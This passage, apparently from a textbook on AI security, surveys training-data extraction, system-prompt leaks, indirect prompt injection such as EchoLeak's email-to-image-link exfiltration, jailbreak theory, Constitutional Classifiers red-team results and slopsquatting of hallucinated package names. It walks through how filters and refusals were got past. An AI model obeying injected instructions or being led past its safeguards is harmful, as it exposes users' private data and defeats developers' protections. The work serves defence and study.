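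Carlini and colleagues call a string "k-eidetic memorised" if someone can extract it from the model and it occurs in at most k training documents. A low k is more worrying, because a string on one web page is more likely to be private than one on thousands. Their attack on GPT-2 revealed no secrets, because all of the model's training text came from the public web. But it showed that a model could reproduce someone's phone number in a setting where that person never meant it to appear. This can also happen in ordinary use, without an attack.

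Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, automated the checking. They gave nine open models random five-token prompts from Wikipedia, had each model generate a billion tokens, and searched that model's training data for exact matches of at least 50 tokens. They chose this length by comparing the training data with news articles written after the data was collected. Apart from quotations, no overlap was longer than 25 tokens, so they doubled this to be safe. The table shows eight of the models.

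| Model | Parameters | Share of output that was memorised | Different memorised passages found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion | 0.160% | 365,479 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 billion | 0.220% | 591,475 |
| RedPajama | 3 billion | 0.772% | 1,596,928 |
| RedPajama | 7 billion | 1.438% | 2,899,995 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 0.453% | 811,384 |
| Pythia, deduplicated training text | 1.4 billion | 0.578% | 837,582 |
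| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 0.548% | 1,281,172 |
| Pythia, deduplicated training text | 6.9 billion | 0.596% | 1,313,758 |

In every model family, the larger model produced more memorised passages. The counts are minimums, since the models kept producing new memorised passages when the researchers generated more text.

Nasr and colleagues found a prompt that made gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, write like a base model instead of a chatbot. The model had seemed to have memorised almost nothing, but with this prompt it produced training text 150 times as often. OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the researchers compared the output with nine terabytes of text from the web. They recovered more than 10,000 training examples for $200. The attack worked only on that model, but it showed that safety training had hidden the memorised text without removing it. Nasr and colleagues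 gave OpenAI 90 days' notice before publishing the attack.

### Extracting books from newer models

Researchers often test newer models on books because they can compare the output with a known text. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models with publicly available weights on 200 books. They moved a 100-token window through each book in steps of ten characters, which gave about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*. For each window, they gave the model the first 50 tokens and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%.

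Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, even in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* almost completely. It produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole *Harry Potter* book when the researchers prompted it with just the first few words. They note that nobody fully understands why models memorise some texts and not others.

Commercial models have safeguards against copying. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue exactly, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied immediately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did not, so the researchers sent randomly altered versions of the request until one worked. To measure how much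 of a book they had recovered, they counted only nearly exact passages with at least 100 matching words. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Altered requests needed | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of asking for more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |
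| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so these figures cannot be used to rank the models. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but it may have memorised more. *Harry Potter* was also unusually easy to extract. Most of the experiments, which covered 13 books, recovered 10% of the text or less. As a control, Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel published in July 2025, after the models were trained, and none of the four could continue it. These models are no longer new, but the procedure still worked on some of them in December 2025, three months after the researchers had reported it to the companies.

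The book experiments show that safeguards can fail, but they are weak evidence of how easily someone could extract a patient's letter, because a popular novel probably appears many times in the training text and the letter may appear only once. The strings that GPT-2 memorised from a single document are more relevant, although that model is much older.

### Disputed measurements

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples, can make the model reproduce more memorised text. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose. The models then reproduced text from books outside the fine-tuning examples, including single passages of more than 460 words. After fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels, they reproduced text by more than 30 other authors, but they reproduced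 far less after fine-tuning on machine-written stories. Liu and colleagues report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books.

Cooper (2026) disputes this percentage in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. Cooper, who co-wrote both of the earlier book studies, agrees that fine-tuning can reveal memorised text but objects to how Liu and colleagues measured it. They generated 100 texts for each excerpt and counted every match of five or more words, while researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Five-word phrases can match by chance, and the detailed plot summary in the prompt may reveal others.

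Liu and colleagues' own figures support much of this criticism. When they fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, the matches covered an average of 49% of a book. But 77% of the covered words were in matches of five to nine words, and less than 6% were in matches of 50 words or more. Those long matches therefore covered only about 3% of an average book. Some books were exceptions. Long matches from GPT-4o covered 69% of *Coraline*, for example, which is far too much to be a coincidence.

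Cooper also criticises the lack of control experiments. Liu and colleagues describe two controls using unrelated books, but these would not show how much a summary of the tested book reveals. A better control would be to summarise a book published after the models' training and see how much of it the same procedure appeared to "extract".

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues turn this kind of comparison into a statistical test. They compute a score for the passage, such as the probability that the model will write it, and do the same for N similar passages that were not in the training text. Then:

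p = (1 + number of control passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If nine of 999 control passages score at least as high as the tested passage, p is 1%. A researcher who claims memorisation only when p is 1% or less will, on average, claim it for at most 1% of passages the model has never seen.

One extraction test used Wikipedia text and OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. Given the start of a passage, the model completed the next ten tokens correctly for about 7.5% of passages from its training text and 1.8% of passages that were not in it. About 24% of the apparent extractions were therefore false alarms.

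The same method can detect memorisation that poses little practical risk. For Llama 3.1 70B, a 50-token passage from a book could have a probability of only 10⁻²⁰ and still be more probable than any comparable passage the model had never seen. The model would have memorised the passage, but an attacker would need about 10²⁰ tries to extract it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore call text extractable only if an attacker is almost certain to get it within a realistic number of tries.

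### Protecting training text

Every user's question goes through the same model, so a deployer can't restrict each user to certain parts of the weights. Protecting sensitive data therefore has to start with training.

Deduplication removes repeated text from the training data. Carlini and colleagues recommend it, but warn that it will not prevent every attack. OpenAI had already removed duplicate documents before training GPT-2. In Nasr and colleagues' experiment, the two Pythia models trained on deduplicated text produced about 3% more memorised passages than their counterparts trained without deduplication. Deduplication may still protect a passage that would otherwise appear hundreds of times, but these results do not suggest that it reduces memorisation overall.

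Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Let D and D′ be two sets of training records that differ in a single record. Let M be the training procedure, which includes some randomness, and S any set of models that it could produce. M is differentially private with parameters ε and δ if, for every such D, D′ and S:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The usual method limits how much each record can influence a training step, then adds random noise. A smaller ε means stronger privacy but requires more noise. If ε is 1 and δ is practically zero, adding a patient's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most 2.7. If a model trained without her record would print her phone number in one answer in a million, adding the record could raise this to at most 2.7 in a million.

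The guarantee is much weaker if her number appears in several records. With ten records, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the model could print the number in up to 2% of answers. Removing duplicates first therefore makes differential privacy more useful. Differential privacy lengthens training and usually makes the model less accurate, because it makes rare examples harder to learn from. Carlini and colleagues gave these drawbacks as the reason GPT-2, GPT-3 and Google's T5 did not use it.

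The hypothetical pharmacy could more simply keep its customers' conversations in a database and look them up when needed, instead of fine-tuning a model on them. It could then check who is asking and delete a record later.

### Leaks from the context

Applications normally hide part of the context from users, but some users find ways to read it. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes how Kevin Liu, a Stanford University student, used one short message to get Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its instructions.

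Telling the model to keep its system prompt secret makes disclosure less likely but can't prevent it. A filter that looks for the exact words of the prompt will miss a translation or paraphrase. Users can also work out some instructions from how the application behaves. The pharmacy should therefore write its system prompt assuming that customers will read it. The instruction "Discuss only this customer's prescriptions" would do no harm if it became public, but a database password would.

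Retrieved documents need stricter protection. If the pharmacy keeps its leaflets and customers' complaint letters in one searchable collection, and the search software can read everything, a customer's question about a side effect could bring another customer's letter into the model's context. A model that keeps the letter private in 99.9% of such cases will still disclose about ten letters in 10,000 such answers. An attacker who keeps rewording the question may succeed much more often.

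The search software should instead check what the logged-in user is allowed to read before it passes any document to the model. If the letter never enters the context, no question can get the model to repeat it from there. The pharmacy has to record who may read each document and keep those permissions up to date, or a former employee may still have access.

### Hidden instructions and EchoLeak

In indirect prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in text that the application later reads, to misuse an authorised user's access. Permission checks do not prevent this misuse. The attacker can steal data if the application reads text the attacker wrote, can access private data, and can send data out.

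EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, met all these conditions. Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. Researchers at the company Aim Security discovered the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack worked:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email that contains instructions for Copilot. They read like an ordinary request to the employee, so Microsoft's filter for prompt injection misses them.
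2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and retrieval adds the email to the context along with confidential information.
3. Copilot follows the hidden instructions and includes an image link in its answer, with the confidential information in the link's address. Microsoft's filter removes outside links, but does not recognise this type.
4. The employee's software automatically tries to load the image. It blocks unapproved websites, but the link uses an approved Microsoft service that fetches other addresses on request. The service contacts the attacker's server and passes on the information.

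The employee doesn't have to click on anything. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw that also involved a malicious email and a link containing private data, but the victim had to click the link. Microsoft learned of that flaw in February 2024 and fixed it in July.

EchoLeak also shows why several imperfect filters may offer less protection than they seem to. If three filters each stopped 90% of attacks independently, only one attack in 1,000 would get past all three. But the researchers at Aim Security could study each filter until they found a way around it, and combine the methods in a single email.

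Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and it became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its entry in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). EchoLeak is evidence that this kind of theft was possible in a widely used product, though Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

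The same analysis describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. An email with invisible instructions could make the feature search a user's Gmail inbox for sensitive data and send it to an attacker's website. Deep Research sent the data from its own service rather than from the user's computer, so an employer monitoring its own network might not have detected the leak. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August.

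### Limiting the damage from prompt injection

David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that developers will ever eliminate prompt injection and advises deployers on how to manage the risk. SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a website form, peaked around 2010 and is now rare because programmers learned to keep commands and data apart. They can't separate the two in language models, so he calls the models "inherently confusable" deputies, meaning that an attacker can trick them into using privileges that the attacker lacks.

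Attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways, so David C tells deployers to be wary of filters that block suspicious phrases and to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection. He advises them to use ordinary software to limit what the application can do, and to watch for failed tool requests, which may come from an attacker still refining their method. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, they may have to do the task without a language model. His argument is based on how current models work, so a new kind of model could change the conclusion.

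One of the simplest protections is to close the routes by which data can leave. *Trust No AI* reports that Amazon's assistant, Amazon Q for Business, stopped displaying clickable links after researchers found that attackers could use them to steal data. Users lose some convenience. Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside emails away from Copilot, which may then miss relevant information. The pharmacy could allow its mail tool to write only to the address in the customer's account, without links or images. An instruction hidden in a leaflet could then no longer cause the tool to send the customer's prescriptions to a stranger.

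David C also recommends a stricter rule, which came out of a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads someone's text, its privileges drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger is allowed to do. The rule would make the pharmacy assistant much less useful, because after reading a manufacturer's leaflet it could no longer look up a prescription or send the customer an answer.

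CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, avoids this problem by using two models, as *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains. A privileged model plans the task from the user's request without seeing untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but cannot use tools. An ordinary software interpreter carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every tool request against a set of rules.

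If a pharmacy customer asks to be emailed the daily limit for her tablets, the privileged model writes a plan to look up her prescription, find the leaflet, read the limit and email it to her. The quarantined model then reads the leaflet and returns the limit. If the leaflet contains an instruction to send her prescriptions to someone else, the quarantined model has no email tool to carry it out and cannot add a step to the plan. The interpreter also blocks email to any address that came from the leaflet.

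In AgentDojo, a collection of tests for agents under attack, CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections and completed tasks about as well as before. However, somebody has to write the rules for each tool. The design is also less suited to requests such as "do what this email asks", because the steps depend on the untrusted text and are hard to plan in advance.

Later work has tried to adapt the idea. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), which considers how companies could use CaMeL, criticizes the restricted form of Python used for the plans. Features such as its flexible data types make it hard to prove in advance where private data could go. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who include some of CaMeL's designers, have set out different designs for different kinds of application, according to David C.

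CaMeL would protect the pharmacy customer's prescriptions better than it would protect her from a wrong dose. An instruction hidden in the leaflet could still make the quarantined model return "eight" instead of "four", and the interpreter would then mail her the wrong limit.

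## Jailbreaking and whether it is a safety or a security failure

In jailbreaking, the user is the attacker and gets the model to break its developer's rules. For example, a customer of the invented pharmacy keeps rewording a question about getting a sedative without a prescription until the assistant answers. An instruction hidden in a leaflet, by contrast, makes the application act against its user.

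*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines the attack more exactly. The attacker tries to get an answer to a request, P, that the developer trained the model to refuse, by sending a modified request, P′. The attacker can chat with the model but can't see its weights or change its system prompt. The attack succeeds if the reply addresses P, even if the reply is wrong.

### Jailbreaking and prompt injection

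People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, but the attackers and victims differ.

| | Jailbreaking | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The user | An outsider who writes text that the model reads |
| Target | The developer's rules, and sometimes the deployer's | The user or the deployer |
| Example from the pharmacy assistant (invented) | A customer gets forbidden advice about sedatives | A line in a leaflet makes the assistant mail prescriptions to a stranger |
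| What the attacker gains | Text that the model was already able to write | The use of someone else's access |
| Main defences | Safety training and classifiers | Limits on tools and outgoing data |

Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", distinguishes it from jailbreaking slightly differently. In a blog post, Willison (2024) complained that people keep using the term when they mean jailbreaking. By his definitions, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, jailbreaking tries to subvert the safety filters built into a model. Prompt injection attacks an application that joins untrusted input to the deployer's trusted prompt. A customer whose message overrides the pharmacy's instruction to discuss only his own prescriptions is therefore injecting a prompt, even though no outsider is involved.

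OWASP describes prompt injection even more broadly, as any manipulated or reworded input that achieves a harmful or unintended result, according to the summary in *Safety and Security Analysis of Large Language Models* (Akiri, Simpson and colleagues, 2025). This description includes most jailbreaks, so a company that reports "prompt injection" attacks may be counting both customers who asked for forbidden advice and outsiders who tried to steal data.

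### Why safety training can fail

Wei and colleagues propose two causes, which they call competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

A model's objectives can compete because developers train it to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims usually agree, but an attacker can look for a request where refusing would conflict with the other two.

The conflict is visible in the mathematics of training. Wei and colleagues give the example of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model whose training method was the basis for GPT-4's. In simplified form, the training maximises:

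reward − β × (distance from the earlier model) + γ × (fit to the pre-training text)

The reward favours refusing harmful requests, while the other two terms keep the model close to what it learned before. If we leave out the last term and use the standard measure of distance between probability distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best possible result for a given request is:

odds of answering after training = odds before training × e^((a − r)/β)

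Here a is the reward for answering and r is the reward for refusing. Suppose the earlier model would answer a plainly worded request 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1), and the rewards multiply these odds by 1/10,000. The trained model then answers about 0.09% of the time. If another wording makes a refusal so unnatural that the earlier odds are 9,000 to 1, the trained model answers 47% of the time with the same rewards. These numbers are invented, and real training only approximates the best result.

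Mismatched generalisation occurs because safety training covers fewer kinds of input than pre-training. A model may have learned from the web to read an unusual way of writing, but its safety training may have included no harmful requests written that way. In the example above, the model might then answer 90% of the time, as if the rewards had never changed its odds.

To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues designed attacks based on each cause and tried them on models that included GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The attacks got answers to all 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from the developers' tests. They succeeded on over 96% of all the requests tried, which also included a larger machine-written set. When the researchers replaced the crucial part of an attack with something neutral, the harmful answers stopped, which suggests that the attacks worked for the proposed reason.

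The evidence is indirect because the researchers could not inspect the training of these commercial models. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two causes a "prominent hypothesis" and describes the reasons for such failures as not well enough understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further evidence for mismatched generalisation.

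If Wei and colleagues are right, building larger models won't solve the problem. More data doesn't remove the conflict between objectives, and a larger model can process more kinds of input, all of which safety training then has to cover. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't follow requests in one unusual written form, so attacks using it mostly produced confused replies. GPT-4 could follow them and sometimes gave harmful answers. Wei and colleagues conclude that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a simpler filter can miss harmful requests written in forms that only the model can process.

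### The argument that a jailbreak is a security failure

The argument has three premises:

1. The guardrail is a property that the system is meant to keep.
2. In a jailbreak, someone deliberately defeats the guardrail.
3. The deliberate defeat of such a property is a security failure.

If all three are true, a jailbreak is a security failure, whether or not anyone comes to harm.

One objection is that the guardrail often protects nothing, because the answer is freely available. The customer, for example, might have found the advice about sedatives with a search engine. Qi and colleagues discuss a similar criticism of jailbreak research, that a jailbroken model's instructions for building a bomb are too naive to be of practical use. They reply that the integrity of the guardrail matters apart from the damage a jailbreak can do today. They expect the dangers to grow as models become more powerful,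 and argue that studying guardrails separately from current harm is good preparation.

This reply correctly separates the kind of failure from its severity, but it leaves open which rules count. Suppose the pharmacy also tells its assistant to keep a formal tone, and a customer talks it into writing a limerick. He has deliberately defeated a rule, but few people would call this a security failure. Qi and colleagues refer to "security-critical" properties, which presumably excludes the limerick. But to decide which properties are critical, the pharmacy has to consider what harm could follow from losing them, even if a particular failure causes none.

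The premise that the user deliberately defeats a safeguard is true of the customer who wants the sedative, but not of everyone who gets past a refusal. A parent who asks about the signs of an overdose and is wrongly refused may reword the question and get an answer that the pharmacy wanted to give. Safeguards can also weaken during a long conversation without anyone trying to defeat them, as OpenAI has admitted. Neither case is an attack, though either might look much like one in the log.

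The premise that deliberately defeating a safeguard is a security failure is more controversial, because the customer is allowed to use the assistant and the jailbreak gives him no access to anyone else's data. But security covers integrity as well as control over access, so unauthorised manipulation is a breach even if it discloses nothing. A householder who tampers with his own electricity meter sees nobody else's records, yet the electricity company has a security problem because it can no longer rely on the meter.

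Another objection is that the harm lies outside the system. If the sedative injures someone, the system has harmed the world, which Bloomfield and Rushby would treat as a matter of safety. Similarly, people call the child-resistant cap on a medicine bottle a safety device, even though a child may try hard to open the bottle and the manufacturer has to make sure that most children fail. In ordinary usage, then, deliberately defeating a protective property is not always a security failure.

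Unlike children, jailbreakers study a defence, change their methods and share what works. Security engineers deal with opponents of this kind, so the premise is most convincing when it is limited to such opponents. The argument then supports calling a jailbreak a security failure when someone knowingly works around a rule that guards against serious harm.

Jailbreaking also involves safety. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests in order to prevent harm, so this guardrail is a safety measure. Protecting it from determined users is a security task, as Qi and colleagues argue.

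### Constitutional Classifiers

A developer can add classifiers that check requests and answers, so that a jailbreak has to defeat the classifiers as well as the model's safety training. Anthropic's best-known version of this defence is meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) focuses on universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that reliably get detailed answers to the vast majority of forbidden questions in a field.

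Sharma and colleagues argue that universal jailbreaks are the most dangerous because someone without expertise would need help with many steps and could not tell which answers were wrong. If an attacker needs detailed answers for ten steps and has an independent 60% chance of getting each one, he gets all ten only 0.6% of the time. Sharma and colleagues use the 60% figure in a similar model, which they describe as illustrative. The calculation leaves out second tries, which would improve his chances.

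Willison was disappointed that Anthropic set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a jailbreak that works for only some of the questions also reveals a worrying gap. His objection is strongest when one answer could do serious harm by itself. The difference between a partial and a universal jailbreak matters more when causing harm requires a long process.

To make the classifiers, the researchers first write a constitution, a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A model without safety training then writes requests and answers of each kind. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples, apply known jailbreak methods to them, and train two classifiers on the results. One checks the user's request. The other checks the answer after every token,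 so users can still read it as the model writes it, and stops it if the estimated risk passes a threshold. If a new type of attack appears, the researchers can revise the constitution and generate new examples.

In the first of Anthropic's three main tests of the classifiers, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking a prototype. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. One report had seemed to succeed, but only because a software error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. However, the prototype was impractical because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

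The researchers later replayed a sample of these attacks against different combinations of defences. The success rates below are the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Defences | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Safety training | About 14% |
| Safety training and the input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Safety training made little difference to these attacks, but the classifiers stopped most of them. The rate without defences was only 16% because participants often changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards. Sharma and colleagues found that many attacks exploited the grading, for example by eliciting very long answers that were bound to contain some of the expected points.

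For the second test, Anthropic built a less restrictive version of the classifiers. The company's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 86% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. They increased computing costs by 23.7%.

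In the third test, a public challenge in February 2025, 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with the guarded model. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the next two, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. The defence had stopped more than 95% of automated attacks, but it failed within a week against people who could keep trying.

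The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout, but in normal use it could update the defence and investigate people who repeatedly set off the classifiers.

### The 2026 successor

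The first classifiers checked requests and answers separately, so they could miss attacks that were recognisable only when the two were read together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer alongside the request. The new classifier was more robust, but increased the cost of the safeguards by half.

To reduce the computation needed, the researchers added a linear probe, which uses the numbers the model produces as it processes text, called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to score how likely the exchange is to be harmful. For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, the researchers estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

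The probe checks every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, the system runs the exchange classifier and combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

A false alarm from the probe therefore uses some computing time but does not by itself cause a refusal. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

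The table compares four versions. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The compute figures cover only the safeguards and are percentages of the compute the earlier system used.

| System | Cost of safeguards | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts | Refusals in ordinary traffic |
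|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the system announced in 2025.

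The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. At the earlier system's rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average. If discoveries are independent, an equally vulnerable system would still have a 12% chance of revealing one or none. The tests also used different models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards between some of them.

Anthropic reports that false refusals fell by 87%, from the 0.38% measured in the 2025 study to 0.05%. In the table, the earlier system refused 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The two intermediate systems refused slightly less traffic than the final one.

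No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of testing. Participants in the bounty programme also found none for the version with two classifiers in sequence, but Cunningham and colleagues report that outside experts did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Outside experts could also find one for the final system. Anthropic was also testing its own product, in one narrow field. Akiri and colleagues, by contrast, found widespread weaknesses in the safety filters of nine models released up to mid-2025.

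A successful jailbreak may also produce a poor answer. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, and it answered 74.2% correctly. When they presented the questions in the style of two jailbreaks, its score fell to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. An attacker without expertise might not notice the errors. But the difference between the two scores suggests that someone could find a jailbreak that reduces accuracy less.

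### What a jailbreak costs

For the invented pharmacy, the most likely harm from a jailbreak is embarrassment. A customer might publish a screenshot of the assistant explaining how to get a sedative illegally. Someone could also be injured by following the advice, though the customer might have found similar advice elsewhere. As long as the lookup and mail tools are tied to the customer's account, a jailbreak cannot expose anyone else's records. The pharmacy should therefore prioritise the checks on its tools over an expensive defence against forbidden answers.

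Anthropic's classifiers would not solve the pharmacy's problem, because their constitution covers weapons, not sedatives. The pharmacy could have new classifiers trained, but they might refuse too many legitimate questions. Sharma and colleagues found that false refusals increased more noticeably for chemistry questions, and a pharmacy's customers often ask about drugs.

Even an imperfect guardrail may help the pharmacy if someone sues. Qi and colleagues suggest, with some caveats, that an American company with no guardrails could be liable for harm its model causes. If the company followed best practice and a user deliberately bypassed the guardrails, a court might decide that the company did not cause the harm. The law is unsettled, partly because the industry has no agreed standard for protecting guardrails.

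Jailbreaks pose a much greater risk for the developer of a highly capable model. If the model could help someone without expertise make a weapon, the forbidden answers may not be freely available elsewhere, and a single successful jailbreak could contribute to many deaths. Jailbreaks can also undermine the decision to release a model. Under the policy Anthropic described in 2025, it could release a model with dangerous abilities if its safeguards reduced the risks to an acceptable level. A universal jailbreak would let anyone who learned the method bypass those safeguards, so Anthropic would have to repair them or reconsider keeping the model available.

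## Failures that belong to both categories

A jailbreak can count as a safety failure or a security failure, depending on whether an analyst classifies failures by intent, by what needs protecting or by the property breached. The category of several other failures also depends on which of the three criteria is used, and classifying a failure wrongly can lead engineers to the wrong repair.

### Invented software packages

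Programmers build much of their software from packages, bundles of code that other people have published on public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A coding assistant sometimes recommends a package that doesn't exist. This is an ordinary hallucination, and if nobody has published a package under that name, the install command just fails. But anyone can publish on these registries, so in an attack known as slopsquatting, an attacker uploads malicious code under the invented name and waits for another programmer to get the same advice.

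In *We Have a Package for You!*, presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. They collected package names from the installation commands in the code and by asking each model which packages its code needed, then checked every name against full package lists from the Python and JavaScript registries. Of 2.23 million recommendations, 19.7% were for packages that did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%.

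An invented name is only useful to an attacker if it comes up again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. An attacker can therefore find names that recur reliably by repeating the same prompt.

Newer models still invent packages. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models in April 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, about the same as for the best models of 2024. The rates may be higher on new prompts, because the models may have seen the published ones in training. An earlier version of the study gave higher rates, mainly because it counted some correct code as hallucinated.

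The five models invented 2,282 different package names, and all five invented 104 of them. Those 104 made up about 42% of all mentions of invented names, so an attacker who registered a few of them could reach users of several companies' models. This concentration also helps defenders, since a registry can block a short list of names, and PyPI already prohibits some.

### Evidence of real attacks

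Attackers have made little use of these names so far. About six months after the test, Churilov found that someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, and that one of the 25 contained malware. The list of 104 names had been public by mistake for most of that time. This had no detectable effect on registrations, but the study was too small to detect anything except a large increase. Old attacks may be a greater concern, because the models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the test.

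*Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, by Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido, traces the spread of one invented package name. In October 2025, someone added 47 machine-written "skills", or instruction files for agents, to a public code repository. At least two included an instruction to run a package called react-codeshift, apparently a blend of the real names jscodeshift and react-codemod. By January 2026, 237 repositories contained the instruction. Eriksen then registered the name with an empty package, which continued to receive one to four downloads a day. He attributes these to agents following the instruction. Nobody was harmed, but an attacker could have registered the name first.

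In a larger case, the motive is in dispute. Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Malware Uses Invisible Dependencies to Infect Dozens of Packages* reports that in October 2025 Koi Security found 126 npm packages, with 86,434 downloads, that fetched hidden code from an outside server. Koi called the campaign PhantomRaven and said it used package names invented by AI assistants and stole passwords and similar credentials. Misal and Raj (2026), in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, found 88 more packages. The hidden code collected email addresses and details of companies' build systems, but Misal and Raj saw no sign that it had taken credentials. In March 2026 the packages' author told them that the aim was to show companies their weaknesses. Misal and Raj had already objected that the packages carried no notice of research and that the author kept changing account names.

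The download figures don't show how many people followed a model's advice. Many of the names Misal and Raj list are real package names without their prefix, which a person could also type by mistake. The same doubt applies to the nearly 800 malicious npm packages that appeared within 48 hours in August 2026. Loupia's *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (2026) links them to AI hallucinations because their names are plausible, but plausible names also deceive people.

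### How the criteria classify an invented package

If failures are classified by intent, a model's invention of a package name is a safety failure, and an attacker's registration of that name is a security matter. Lin and colleagues describe this sequence in general terms, saying that a safety flaw becomes a security risk once an adversary can exploit it. But PhantomRaven can't be firmly classified by intent until someone establishes what its author wanted.

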